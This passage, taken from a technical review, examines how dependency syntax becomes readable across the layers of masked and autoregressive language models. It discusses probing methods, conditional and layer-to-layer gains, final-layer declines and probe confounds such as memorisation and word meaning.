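| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | shared dimensions for number and gender | up to 13 languages | 13 and 17 of 25 | 0.52 and 0.68 |
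| BLOOM, 1.7 and 176 billion parameters | grammatical features of words | 17 languages | only an average over layers | unknown |
| LLaMA-7B | labels of known links | 20 languages | no layer curve | unknown |

With the same probe, Llama-2 and Mistral peak earlier than BERT-large, and mGPT's best layer for labels is slightly earlier than mBERT's. For links, mGPT and mBERT peak at the same relative depth. GPT-2 and BERT-base also peak at the same point. The table therefore shows no consistent sign that autoregressive training moves the peak.

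Every tree score for an autoregressive model in the table comes from English. Japanese or Turkish would be a stronger test because most heads in these languages follow their dependents. Training DepProbe at every layer of Gemma-3 or Qwen3 on Japanese or Turkish UD treebanks would show whether the peak stays in the middle.

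## Why does syntactic information build up towards the middle layers?

At layer 0, a probe's score depends only on the words and their positions. Each later layer adds context, and the score reflects what the layers so far have added and kept. In masked models, most of the improvement comes in the first few layers, well before the peak.

### What a probe can recover without learned context

Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on mBERT's layer 0 and on two partly or fully random versions of the model. The table gives unweighted averages over their five languages, in per cent.

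| Vectors | RelAcc | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random mBERT | 61.1 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | 69.8 | 40.4 | 31.3 |
| mBERT, layer 0 | 69.6 | 46.7 | 35.3 |
| mBERT, layer 6 for links and layer 7 for labels | 88.0 | 74.6 | 68.6 |

At layer 0, the probe labels between 65% (English) and 75% (German) of words correctly but finds only 43% to 50% of heads. Many labels are easy to predict because words such as "my" have typical roles, whereas the head of "my" depends on the rest of the sentence. Word order probably helps the probe find some heads even at this layer, since BERT's embeddings include positions and many heads are next to their dependents.

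Adding random layers on top of the trained embeddings lowers UAS, by 12 points in Arabic, and leaves label accuracy within a point of layer 0 in every language. Mixing in the surrounding words is therefore not enough, and the model has to learn which information to combine.

The trained layers add 18 points to label accuracy and 28 to UAS, so finding heads depends more on context than labelling does. They add almost the same amounts on nonce sentences (18.5 and 27.7 points). On average, mBERT's drop on nonce sentences is already present at layer 0, and the gain across layers hardly depends on familiar combinations of words.

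### Conditional probing

Subtracting the layer-0 score can understate what a later layer adds, because later layers also lose information. For example, *Echoes of BERT* (2025) covers 25 models, from BERT-base to the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, and finds that a word's identity is easy to read in early layers but becomes harder to read in later ones, while inflectional features such as number and tense stay readable throughout.

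Suppose a probe can correctly label 65 of 100 words from layer 0. From a later layer, it can label 25 of the other words but none of the first 65, because that layer has lost the information it needs for them. Subtracting the first score from the second gives 25 − 65 = −40, but a probe with access to both layers could label 90 words, a gain of 25 over layer 0 alone.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this gain. If $B$ is the baseline vector, here from layer 0, and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector from layer $\ell$, the gain is

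$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;h^{(\ell)}]\big)-\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf{0}]\big)$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. The zeros in the second probe replace the missing layer, so both probes have inputs of the same size.

The method also needs a suitable notion of information. In standard information theory, processing a sentence cannot add information about its tree, because anything computed from the sentence was already implicit in it. An encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable version. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure how well a restricted set of functions $\mathcal V$, such as linear classifiers, can predict a property $Y$ from a vector $R$:

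$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[r](y)\big]$$

This is the lowest average prediction loss that any function in $\mathcal V$ can achieve. A layer can reduce it by making structure easier for these functions to extract, even if the sentence already determined that structure.

They applied the method to RoBERTa-base, a masked English model with 12 layers. A linear probe predicted UD labels with an accuracy of 66.9% at layer 0, 82.1% at layer 1 and 86.7% at layer 4, the best layer. About three quarters of the improvement therefore occurs by layer 1. Conditioning on layer 0 gives a similar result, with a gain of 0.70 bits at layer 1 and 0.87 at layer 4. The exact position of the accuracy peak means little, because accuracy stays within half a point of the maximum from layer 3 to layer 9.

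Conditioning on layer 0 makes more difference for parts of speech. Ordinary scores decline after layer 4, but the amount of information that layer 0 lacks stays almost constant from layer 3 to layer 11. Most of the decline therefore comes from losing information that was already available from the word itself.

A recent extension, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), divides the conditional gain by the headroom, which is the difference between what the baseline can predict and what the full input can predict. Headroom also affects how we read the mBERT baselines. If perfect accuracy is the ceiling, mBERT's layers close 61% of the gap for labels and 52% for heads. Heads gain more points partly because their accuracy is lower at layer 0.

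### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, compare each layer with the one before it instead of with layer 0. Their local gain is

$$\mathrm{LCP}_\ell=\mathrm{Acc}\big([h^{(\ell)};h^{(\ell-1)}]\big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

They set negative gains to zero, then calculate each layer's share of the total gain.

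The layer with the highest accuracy can differ from the layer that adds the most. In a simplified example where gains are measured by subtraction, accuracy is 30% at layer 0 and 40%, 45%, 46% and 44% at layers 1 to 4. Layer 3 has the highest accuracy but adds only one point, while layer 1 adds 10 of the 16 points gained between layers 0 and 3.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. A small neural network used a single word's vector to predict how many positions away the word's head was. Another task was to locate the head's head, which should require more information about the tree. The results below are averages over the seven models.

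| | Head | Head's head |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the largest local gain | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of gains from layer 1 | 20% | 16% |
| Share of gains from layers 1 and 2 | 47% | 40% |
| Share of gains from layers 1 to 3 | 67% | 61% |

Accuracy thus peaks in the middle, close to mBERT's peak for dependency trees, but about two thirds of the gains come in the first quarter of the network. The true share may be even higher, because the method discards negative gains and random fluctuations in later layers can therefore only increase those layers' shares.

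The models vary widely in how much of the gain comes from the early layers. For heads, layers 1 to 3 supply 79% of the gains in the Czech and English models but only 27% in the Hebrew one. Kunz and Kuhlmann decline to attribute this to the languages, since the models also differ in training data and other details. They also point out that transformers can carry information past a layer unchanged. If information became harder to read at one layer and easier again at the next, the method would count the recovered information as new.

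The layer where accuracy peaks and the layer with the largest local gain can put two tasks in opposite orders. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared words used as their most frequent part of speech with words used as a less frequent one, such as "walk" as a noun if it is usually a verb. The less frequent uses should need more context, and accuracy on them peaks later, at layer 6.1 on average compared with 3.6 for the most frequent uses. But their largest local gain comes earlier, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1. A task that needs context may not need many layers, because layer 1 already has access to the whole sentence.

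### Which links appear first?

Early gains could come mainly from easy links, with harder ones following later. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this by scoring different parts of the tree separately. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the large-scale structure consists of the links from "received" to its direct dependents, "film", "reviews" and "from". The small units are the phrases headed by these dependents, with links such as "the"–"film" and "positive"–"reviews".

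For each layer, a structural probe reads a weighted sum of the vectors from layer 0 up to that layer and produces a complete tree. The researchers compute UUAS separately for the large-scale structure and for each type of small unit, then apply Tenney and colleagues' expected-layer formula to each set of scores. A higher expected layer means that, on average, UUAS improved at later layers.

The researchers tested BERT-base and BERT-large on 50,000 single-clause English sentences from Wikipedia, using trees from an automatic parser. In both models and all four sentence types, the links around the main verb had the highest expected layer. Subjects, objects and prepositional phrases formed in earlier layers, a pattern the researchers call bottom-up.

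The distance between linked words could produce the same pattern. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that the expected layer for dependency labels in BERT-base rises with this distance. Dependency labels had a lower expected layer than named entities within every length range, but a higher one when the researchers compared long dependencies with short names. By choosing different mixes of lengths, they could order seven tasks in 196 different ways.

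Links to the main verb are often longer than links inside a phrase. In "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", "senators" is five words from "avoid", while "spicy" is next to "dishes". BERT may therefore recover short links before long ones, regardless of their place in the tree. Comparing main-verb links with phrase-internal links of the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

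In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) object more broadly to explaining BERT by layer depth. Using a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those across layers.

### Does the timing affect agreement?

*Derivational Probing* also tests whether the order matters for BERT's predictions. The researchers gave BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 pairs of sentences like the one about the senators, with "avoid" in one version and the ungrammatical "avoids" in the other. BERT-base scored the grammatical version higher in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

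In BERT-base, the links around the main verb formed earlier in the failures than in the successes, while in BERT-large they formed later. The paper concludes that there may be a best range of layers for connecting the subject to the verb, and that connecting them too early or too late leads to errors.

This evidence is weak because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the error bars show variation between probe training runs, not between sentences. The two models also deviate in opposite directions, and the experiment did not test whether changing the timing changes accuracy.

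Confusion about the subject cannot easily explain the two failures that the paper illustrates. Both have a plural noun between subject and verb, as in "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Even a model that mistook "architects" for the subject should prefer "avoid".

### What the peak means

A layer's score is the layer-0 score plus all the net changes since then. The score stops rising when a layer removes or obscures at least as much structure as it makes readable, so the net change near the peak is close to zero. A probe can recover the most accumulated structure at the peak, but the peak doesn't show where the model computed it. In mBERT, trees are easiest to recover from layers 6 to 8, depending on the probe, though earlier layers may have computed most of the structure.

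*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides separate evidence for this distinction. The researchers recorded the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps before the model added them to the running vector, so they examined what each layer contributes rather than what has accumulated. They found few units that respond to syntax in the middle layers. Agreement involved mainly feed-forward units, while relations that often span longer distances, such as the link between a question word and the gap it fills, involved mainly attention units. The result supports the distinction only indirectly, because counting responsive units does not measure how well syntactic trees can be recovered.

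Most of the evidence on dependency gains comes from masked models. The random baselines use mBERT, the conditional results for dependency labels come mainly from RoBERTa, and the local gains come from monolingual BERT models. Chen and Chin found that syntactic information rises to a plateau in the middle layers of 13 autoregressive models, but the total at each layer does not separate what that layer adds from what it loses.

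An appendix to *Derivational Probing* covers the small and medium versions of GPT-2, using the same sentences and links as for BERT. In GPT-2, the small units and the links around the main verb have similar expected layers, so they appear to form in parallel. Longer links therefore do not come later in every model. The paper cautions that its method captures only the order across layers, not the order in which GPT-2 builds structure from word to word.

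Experiments with artificial languages show that autoregressive models can build whole hierarchies. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained GPT models on text generated by context-free grammars, whose rules expand symbols into strings of other symbols. The models never saw the resulting trees, but a linear probe recovered the trees' symbols almost perfectly. The paper suggests that the models use something like dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and combines the results. A theoretical study, *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), cites earlier work showing that network depth is essential for learning such hierarchies efficiently, even when every sentence has a tree of the same shape. Both results could help explain why structure builds up over several layers, but natural languages are less regular than these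 grammars.

In mGPT, only the steep early rise in label scores needs explaining, because its English scores for heads are nearly flat across the layers.

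## What happens to syntax in the final layers of each kind of model?

Probe scores for mBERT fall steeply in the highest layers, while mGPT's label scores fall only slightly and its link scores hardly change. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) give the fullest explanation of such declines in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained small transformers on the same text with different objectives and found that the upper layers replace information about context with information needed for the output. Their explanation fits mBERT's curve but seems to predict a larger decline in mGPT than Arps and colleagues observed.

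### Three models trained on the same text

Voita and colleagues compared a masked model, an autoregressive model and the encoder of a translation model, the part that turns the source sentence into vectors for a second network to translate. Each had six layers and 512-dimensional vectors. All three started from the same weights and were trained on the same English text, 5.8 million sentences in the main experiment. The conclusions were the same with larger and smaller datasets and with other starting weights.

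This design removes the differences in size, data and vocabulary that complicate any comparison of mBERT with mGPT. It still does not separate the effect of the prediction task from the effect of context direction, because the autoregressive model uses only earlier words.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a principle for deciding what a compressed representation should keep. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the output to predict and $T$ the representation, the best $T$ maximises

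$$I(T;Y)-\beta\,I(T;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards information about the output, and the second penalises information about the input, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. A good representation therefore leaves out information about the input that doesn't help predict the output.

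Voita and colleagues used this formula only to interpret models trained in the usual way. A masked model has to predict the word at a given position, while an autoregressive model has to predict the word after it, so the two should keep different information.

Other positions also use information from a token's vector, so the middle layers must keep some information that is irrelevant to the token's own output. In the last layer of a masked or autoregressive model, the vector is used only for that output, because no layer follows.

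### What happened to the words

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Voita and colleagues therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They measured how much information a vector's cluster gave about its token. If every cluster held vectors for only one token, knowing the cluster would be enough to identify the token.

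Information about the input token fell steadily with depth in the autoregressive model, and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. This is possible because attention can bring lost information back to a single position from other positions, although a whole layer cannot regain information that the layer below has lost.

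The input and output tokens were identical in this test of the masked model, so Voita and colleagues also examined positions where a random token had replaced the original. Deeper layers held less information about the random token and more about the original. The top layers therefore build a prediction of the original token, which in ordinary text is the same as the input token.

They also measured how much the vectors change from one layer to the next, using a form of canonical correlation analysis. This method finds linear combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate as strongly as possible. The similarity is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the vectors less than the one before. The other two models did not show this steady decrease, which is consistent with a late shift towards prediction.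 In the masked model, rare tokens changed more than frequent ones during this shift.

### What happened to syntax

For syntax, Voita and colleagues used nearest neighbours instead of a trained probe. They collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, found the closest vectors to each occurrence at every layer, and counted how often these neighbours shared its syntactic tag.

The tags were CCG supertags, which come from the theory of Combinatory Categorial Grammar and specify what a word combines with on each side. In "my snake refuses food", "refuses" has the tag $(S\backslash NP)/NP$, meaning it takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. An automatic tagger supplied the tags. They describe a word's grammatical surroundings but do not identify its head, so the results are more comparable to DepProbe's label scores than to its link scores.

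In the masked model, neighbours shared supertags less often in the higher layers. The words immediately beside a token mattered most at layer 2 and less after that. Voita and colleagues describe the model as first encoding context, partly losing the token's identity, and then reconstructing the token.

The full supertag is a poor measure of syntax in the autoregressive model because it depends partly on later words, which the model cannot see. Voita and colleagues therefore split each tag into one part about earlier words and another about later words. Agreement on the earlier part rose over the lower layers and then fell, while information about the later part grew. This suggests that the model first encodes the syntax of the text so far, then discards much of it as it forms a prediction.

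### How well does this explain mBERT?

The top two layers of a six-layer model are its last third, which in mBERT corresponds to layers 9 to 12, just above the peak for dependency trees. The position therefore fits, and so does the steep decline.

Some of the tokens BERT has to predict in training are not masked, and *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) argues that BERT therefore learns to reproduce unmasked tokens that fit their context. Researchers probe BERT in this situation when they give it complete sentences. This addresses the possible objection that probing differs from BERT's training, which is mainly on masked tokens.

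Models with other objectives provide a further check. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, probed three 12-layer English models on five tasks, including dependency labels:

- BERT restores hidden tokens.
- XLNet predicts tokens in varying orders, so it learns from words on both sides.
- ELECTRA judges whether another network has replaced each token.

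Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression, or how much a layer's vectors shorten a description of the correct labels. This reflects both the probe's accuracy and how much training data it needs. Compared with BERT, linguistic information was concentrated in later layers in ELECTRA and in earlier layers in XLNet. They suggest that recovering tokens is a surface task that displaces contextual information, whereas detecting replaced tokens requires context up to the last layer. But scores fell towards the last layer in ELECTRA too, so token reconstruction cannot be the only reason for such declines.

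They also fine-tuned the models on the sentence-inference task MNLI. Linguistic information then usually moved to earlier layers, which they attribute to losses in the final layers. This is more direct evidence that the objective shapes the final layers, because the models were the same except for further training on a new task.

### Does BERT restore the word?

The evidence that BERT itself restores word identity near the top is weaker. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form and its inflection. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for English, in per cent, at different relative depths.

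| Model | Dictionary form, 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Inflection, 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| BERT-large | 73.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 | 97.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
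| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 97.4 | 96.2 |

In both BERT models, the dictionary form is harder to extract from the last layer than from the layer three quarters of the way through. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a mapping from each layer's vectors in BERT-base back to the input tokens, and the tokens also became gradually harder to identify in later layers. Neither result shows the recovery that Voita and colleagues found.

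The output classifier may explain part of the disagreement. BERT applies one more learned transformation between its last layer and the vocabulary, so some of the token reconstruction could happen there. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) reports that this output layer can reconstruct an unmasked sentence fairly well from any hidden layer, so token identity also remains largely recoverable throughout the model.

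Comparing DeBERTa-v3-large with BERT-large gives some support to the reconstruction account. The two have the same number of layers, but DeBERTa-v3-large is trained on ELECTRA's task, so it does not have to restore words at its output. Its accuracy on dictionary forms drops to 30.9%, compared with 53.1% for BERT-large. Restoring words may therefore slow the loss of word identity in BERT without reversing it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in other ways.

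### Why does mGPT lose so little?

In the upper layers, mGPT's label scores fall only slightly, whereas the small autoregressive model's syntax scores fall clearly. Labels are a better test than links here because mGPT's link scores barely rose in the first place. Tree recovery also declined only moderately near the output in Chen and Chin's 13 autoregressive models. The explanations below are hypotheses that Arps and colleagues did not test.

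mGPT has four times as many layers as the models of Voita and colleagues, so its shift towards prediction could be more gradual or start later. But its last layer still has to predict the next token, and greater depth does not obviously preserve the information there. Li and Subramani found that accuracy on inflection falls by 6.2 points between the middle and the end of GPT-2 small (12 layers) and by 5.8 points in GPT-2 XL (48 layers). With 32 layers, Llama-3-8B is shallower than GPT-2 XL but loses only 1.2 points. Within the GPT-2 family, at least, depth makes almost no difference to this loss, although inflection is much easier to decode than a dependency tree.

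Nearest neighbours and trained probes can give different results because nearest neighbours depend on the whole vector, while a probe can ignore most of it. Suppose the first coordinate encodes a word's grammatical role (1 for subject, −1 for object) and the second encodes the predicted next word. Two subjects have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10), and an object has (−1, 0). The first subject is 2 away from the object and 10 away from the other subject, so its nearest neighbour has the wrong role. A linear probe that reads only the first coordinate classifies all three correctly.

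The same could happen in mGPT. DepProbe's distance matrix uses at most 128 of mGPT's 2,048 dimensions, so next-token predictions could come to dominate the vector while the tree remains readable. Graichen and colleagues also note that studies usually describe the middle layers as encoding syntax more strongly than other layers, not as the only layers that encode it.

This could explain why the drop is large in the nearest-neighbour results but small in mGPT. It cannot explain why mBERT falls more than mGPT, because Arps and colleagues used the same probe on both. Computing nearest neighbours and DepProbe scores on the same layers of both models would show how much the drop depends on the measure.

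The grammar of the earlier words helps to predict the next one. After "my snake refuses", for instance, an object or "to" is likely. Under the information bottleneck principle, mGPT should keep the syntax that helps with this prediction. When mBERT reads an unmasked sentence, the word it has to output is already in the input, so syntax adds little to the prediction. This would explain why mBERT loses more syntactic information in its final layers, although the small autoregressive model did lose information about earlier grammar.

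An average over all words could also hide opposite trends. Voita and colleagues found that information about the grammar of earlier words fell while information about later words grew. In mGPT's upper layers, the labels of words that follow their heads might therefore become harder to predict, while the labels of words that precede their heads become easier. More than half of English words precede their heads in UD, so the two trends could largely cancel out. Arps and colleagues report scores by direction only for layer 12, the layer they selected. Scores by direction for every layer would test whether the trends differ.

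### Later evidence on output preparation

The logit lens tracks a prediction through a model by applying the model's output classifier to the vectors of earlier layers. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025), the correct next token appears roughly in the middle layers of an autoregressive model, and later layers mainly raise its probability. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found a sharp change in the probability of known next words between the second-to-last and last layers of both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Such a change would be consistent with mBERT's label scores, which fall most steeply in the last layer. Results for the last layer may therefore not hold for the layers just below it.

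The 2019 autoregressive model steadily loses word identity across its layers, but some newer ones do not. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token in models that include Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was lowest around the middle layers, partly recovered, and then fell again near the output. Li and Subramani's figures show the same pattern for Gemma-2 and Llama-3, but a steady decline for the GPT-2 models. These newer models therefore do not steadily replace information about the input token with information about the next token. Word identity is hardest to recover near the layers where dependency trees are easiest to recover, which resembles the context-encoding stage of the masked model.

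Final layers are also rarely the best choice for tasks other than parsing. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (*Layer by Layer*, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that use sentence vectors, such as classification and clustering. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by an average of 2% to 16%. The researchers suggest that the last layer can specialise too much in the training objective. They found the best layers around the middle. Rizwan and colleagues instead found a dip there on similar tasks and the best scores in the last few layers, though often not in the final layer itself.

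### Language-specific final layers

The last layers of a multilingual model must also produce words in the right language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) found that the second layer of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had about 7,000 neurons that respond mainly to one language. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, but the number rose again near the final layer. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found a similar concentration in the first and last few layers, and proposed that the last layers turn shared meanings back into the syntax and vocabulary of the target language.

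Newer models differ somewhat. In Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found these neurons mostly in the later layers. The logit lens showed English words early on, and target-language words appeared sharply only in the very last layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) attributes part of this shift to neurons that move vectors from a shared space into a separate space for each language.

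If mGPT works similarly, its final layers need grammatical information to choose the right word order and endings, which could help keep syntax readable. Arps and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so a shift into language-specific spaces would not lower the DepProbe scores either. It could lower the scores of a probe trained on one language and tested on another, so cross-lingual transfer might fall more steeply near mGPT's output than same-language scores do. None of these studies measured dependency trees, so both effects are conjectures.

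Work on language identity also shows that information can stay readable when it is less prominent. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. Its representations of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences overlapped more at layer 8 than at layer 16. But a linear classifier distinguished about 200 languages almost equally well at every layer, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.88 and 0.91. Syntax in mGPT could likewise be less prominent but still readable, though in the upper layers rather than the middle ones.

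### Matched encoders and decoders

The Ettin models, the matched encoders and decoders from *Seq vs Seq*, now make larger versions of the 2019 experiment possible. They come in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with 7 to 28 layers, and within each size only the training objective and the attention pattern differ. The two largest both have 28 layers, so comparing them would show the effect of size at a fixed depth.

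So far, comparisons of this kind have focused on how useful the models are. Voita and colleagues suggested that masked training might produce better general-purpose vectors because autoregressive models lose information about the past and have no access to future tokens. The Ettin encoders do outperform the decoders on classification and retrieval, as predicted. However, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), which also compares models of equal size and architecture, found that autoregressive training followed by masked training is a data-efficient way to build an encoder. Losing information near the output therefore does not seem to prevent an autoregressive model from becoming a good encoder after masked training.

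The Ettin decoders that were trained further with a masked objective, on 50 billion more tokens, predict a masked token from the vector at the position before it. They could help separate two explanations for mBERT's decline. If syntax falls because the last layer has to reproduce the word at its own position, these decoders should show a smaller fall than the ordinary Ettin encoders. If masked training with two-sided context is enough to cause the fall, it should be similar in both. The masked training was short compared with the original training, so a small fall could also be left over from the autoregressive stage. The training data is mostly English, so a direct test of the explanation for mBERT and mGPT would require matched multilingual encoders and decoders.

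## How much of the peak comes from the probe and the data?

Each layer curve depends on a probe and a treebank as well as on the model. Errors from the probe or treebank can move the peak only if their size varies between layers. Suppose layers 4, 7 and 11 would score 70, 78 and 72 if the probe measured only syntax. A shortcut that adds 5 points at every layer gives 75, 83 and 77, so layer 7 is still the best. A shortcut that adds 12 points at layer 4, 3 at layer 7 and none at layer 11 gives 82, 81 and 72, which moves the peak to layer 4.

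### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe could memorise each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this risk by training the same probe on a control task that assigns each word a random label. In the control task for parts of speech, "snake" might always be labelled a determiner and "my" an adverb. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

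At the first contextual layer of ELMo, an English recurrent network from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe built from a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural probe's score is weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can memorise almost any labelling.

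For dependency heads, the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The bilinear probe in the table compares two word vectors using a single matrix. Dropout hides random parts of the input during training.

| Probe | Correct heads (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
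| Network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. For parts of speech, the linear probe was slightly more accurate at ELMo's first contextual layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective at the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at the first layer, so the probe relies on it more. They report the same pattern for dependency heads, but in their figures for the bilinear probe, the first layer was both more selective (6.7 against 6.2) and 5 points more accurate.

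In BERT models, word identity is easiest to read in the lower layers. Memorisation should therefore raise scores in those layers, shift the peak towards them and make the decline above it look steeper. It is unlikely to create a peak at layer 7. Chi and colleagues' copy of mBERT with random upper layers supports this, since it kept the trained word embeddings but scored about the same at every layer. In some newer autoregressive models, word identity is hardest to read near the middle, so memorisation would make a peak there less likely.

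*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. In a control task, "love" is either always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible solver only memorises. Control accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe can learn to parse from context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that gap, called selectivity, it ranked as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

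Researchers still use the method, for example on parts of speech in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a different shortcut that probes could exploit, a vector's position in a chain of reasoning. One control assigns random labels by position, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. A similar control for syntax could shuffle trees among sentences of equal length, so that a probe can learn only which positions tend to be linked. Running it at every layer would show how much of each score comes from position.

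### Does the probe rely on word meaning?

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They used a set of 1,361 pseudowords with regular English endings and inserted them wherever the part of speech and inflection matched, so the dependency trees stayed the same. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on ordinary sentences, then tested them on both the original and the altered sentences.

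One of their probes learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the correct tree. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the Jabberwocky sentences, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of static word vectors and positions. The other is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, scored by rank correlation. Its baseline assigns one typical tree to all sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for linking neighbouring words.

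The GPT-2 result may understate how much syntax the model encodes. When a tokenizer split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the vector of its first piece, and tokenizers are more likely to split invented words than common ones. GPT-2 computes that vector without seeing the rest of the word, so the vector may not reflect the ending that marks the word as a noun or a verb.

They also caution that the drops may reflect weaknesses in the probes rather than in the models. Training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences too would be a fairer test, but they did not have enough pseudowords to do this. They conclude only that these probes fail to isolate syntax, not that BERT lacks it.

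The test cannot locate a peak because it covered only every fourth layer and only the best layer's result was reported. The nonce treebanks of Arps and colleagues are more informative about depth. On nonce sentences, mBERT's link scores dropped by an amount that hardly varied with depth, so reliance on meaning lowers that curve without moving the peak. For labels, this reliance only makes the early rise look somewhat steeper than it is on nonce sentences.

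### What models trained on shuffled text show

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa-base on sentences with shuffled words. For some versions, the shuffling kept short chunks of neighbouring words together. They trained another version only on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its training text contained no real sentences. They then trained parsing probes on sentences in normal order.

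The table gives UAS on English newspaper text for a small neural network and a linear probe. The last column shows how often the model itself ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one in sentences with another noun between subject and verb. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training text | UAS, network | UAS, linear | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, chunks of up to four words kept | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
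| Shuffled, chunks of two words kept | 84.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Fully shuffled | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

The random-word model could not have learned syntax, but the network probe still reached 80.1% on it. Most of that score must come from the probe's training and from information about words and positions. With a stronger parser on top, the fully shuffled model scored slightly higher than the normal one (95.9% against 95.4%). Verb agreement tests, which need no trained probe, separate the models much better.

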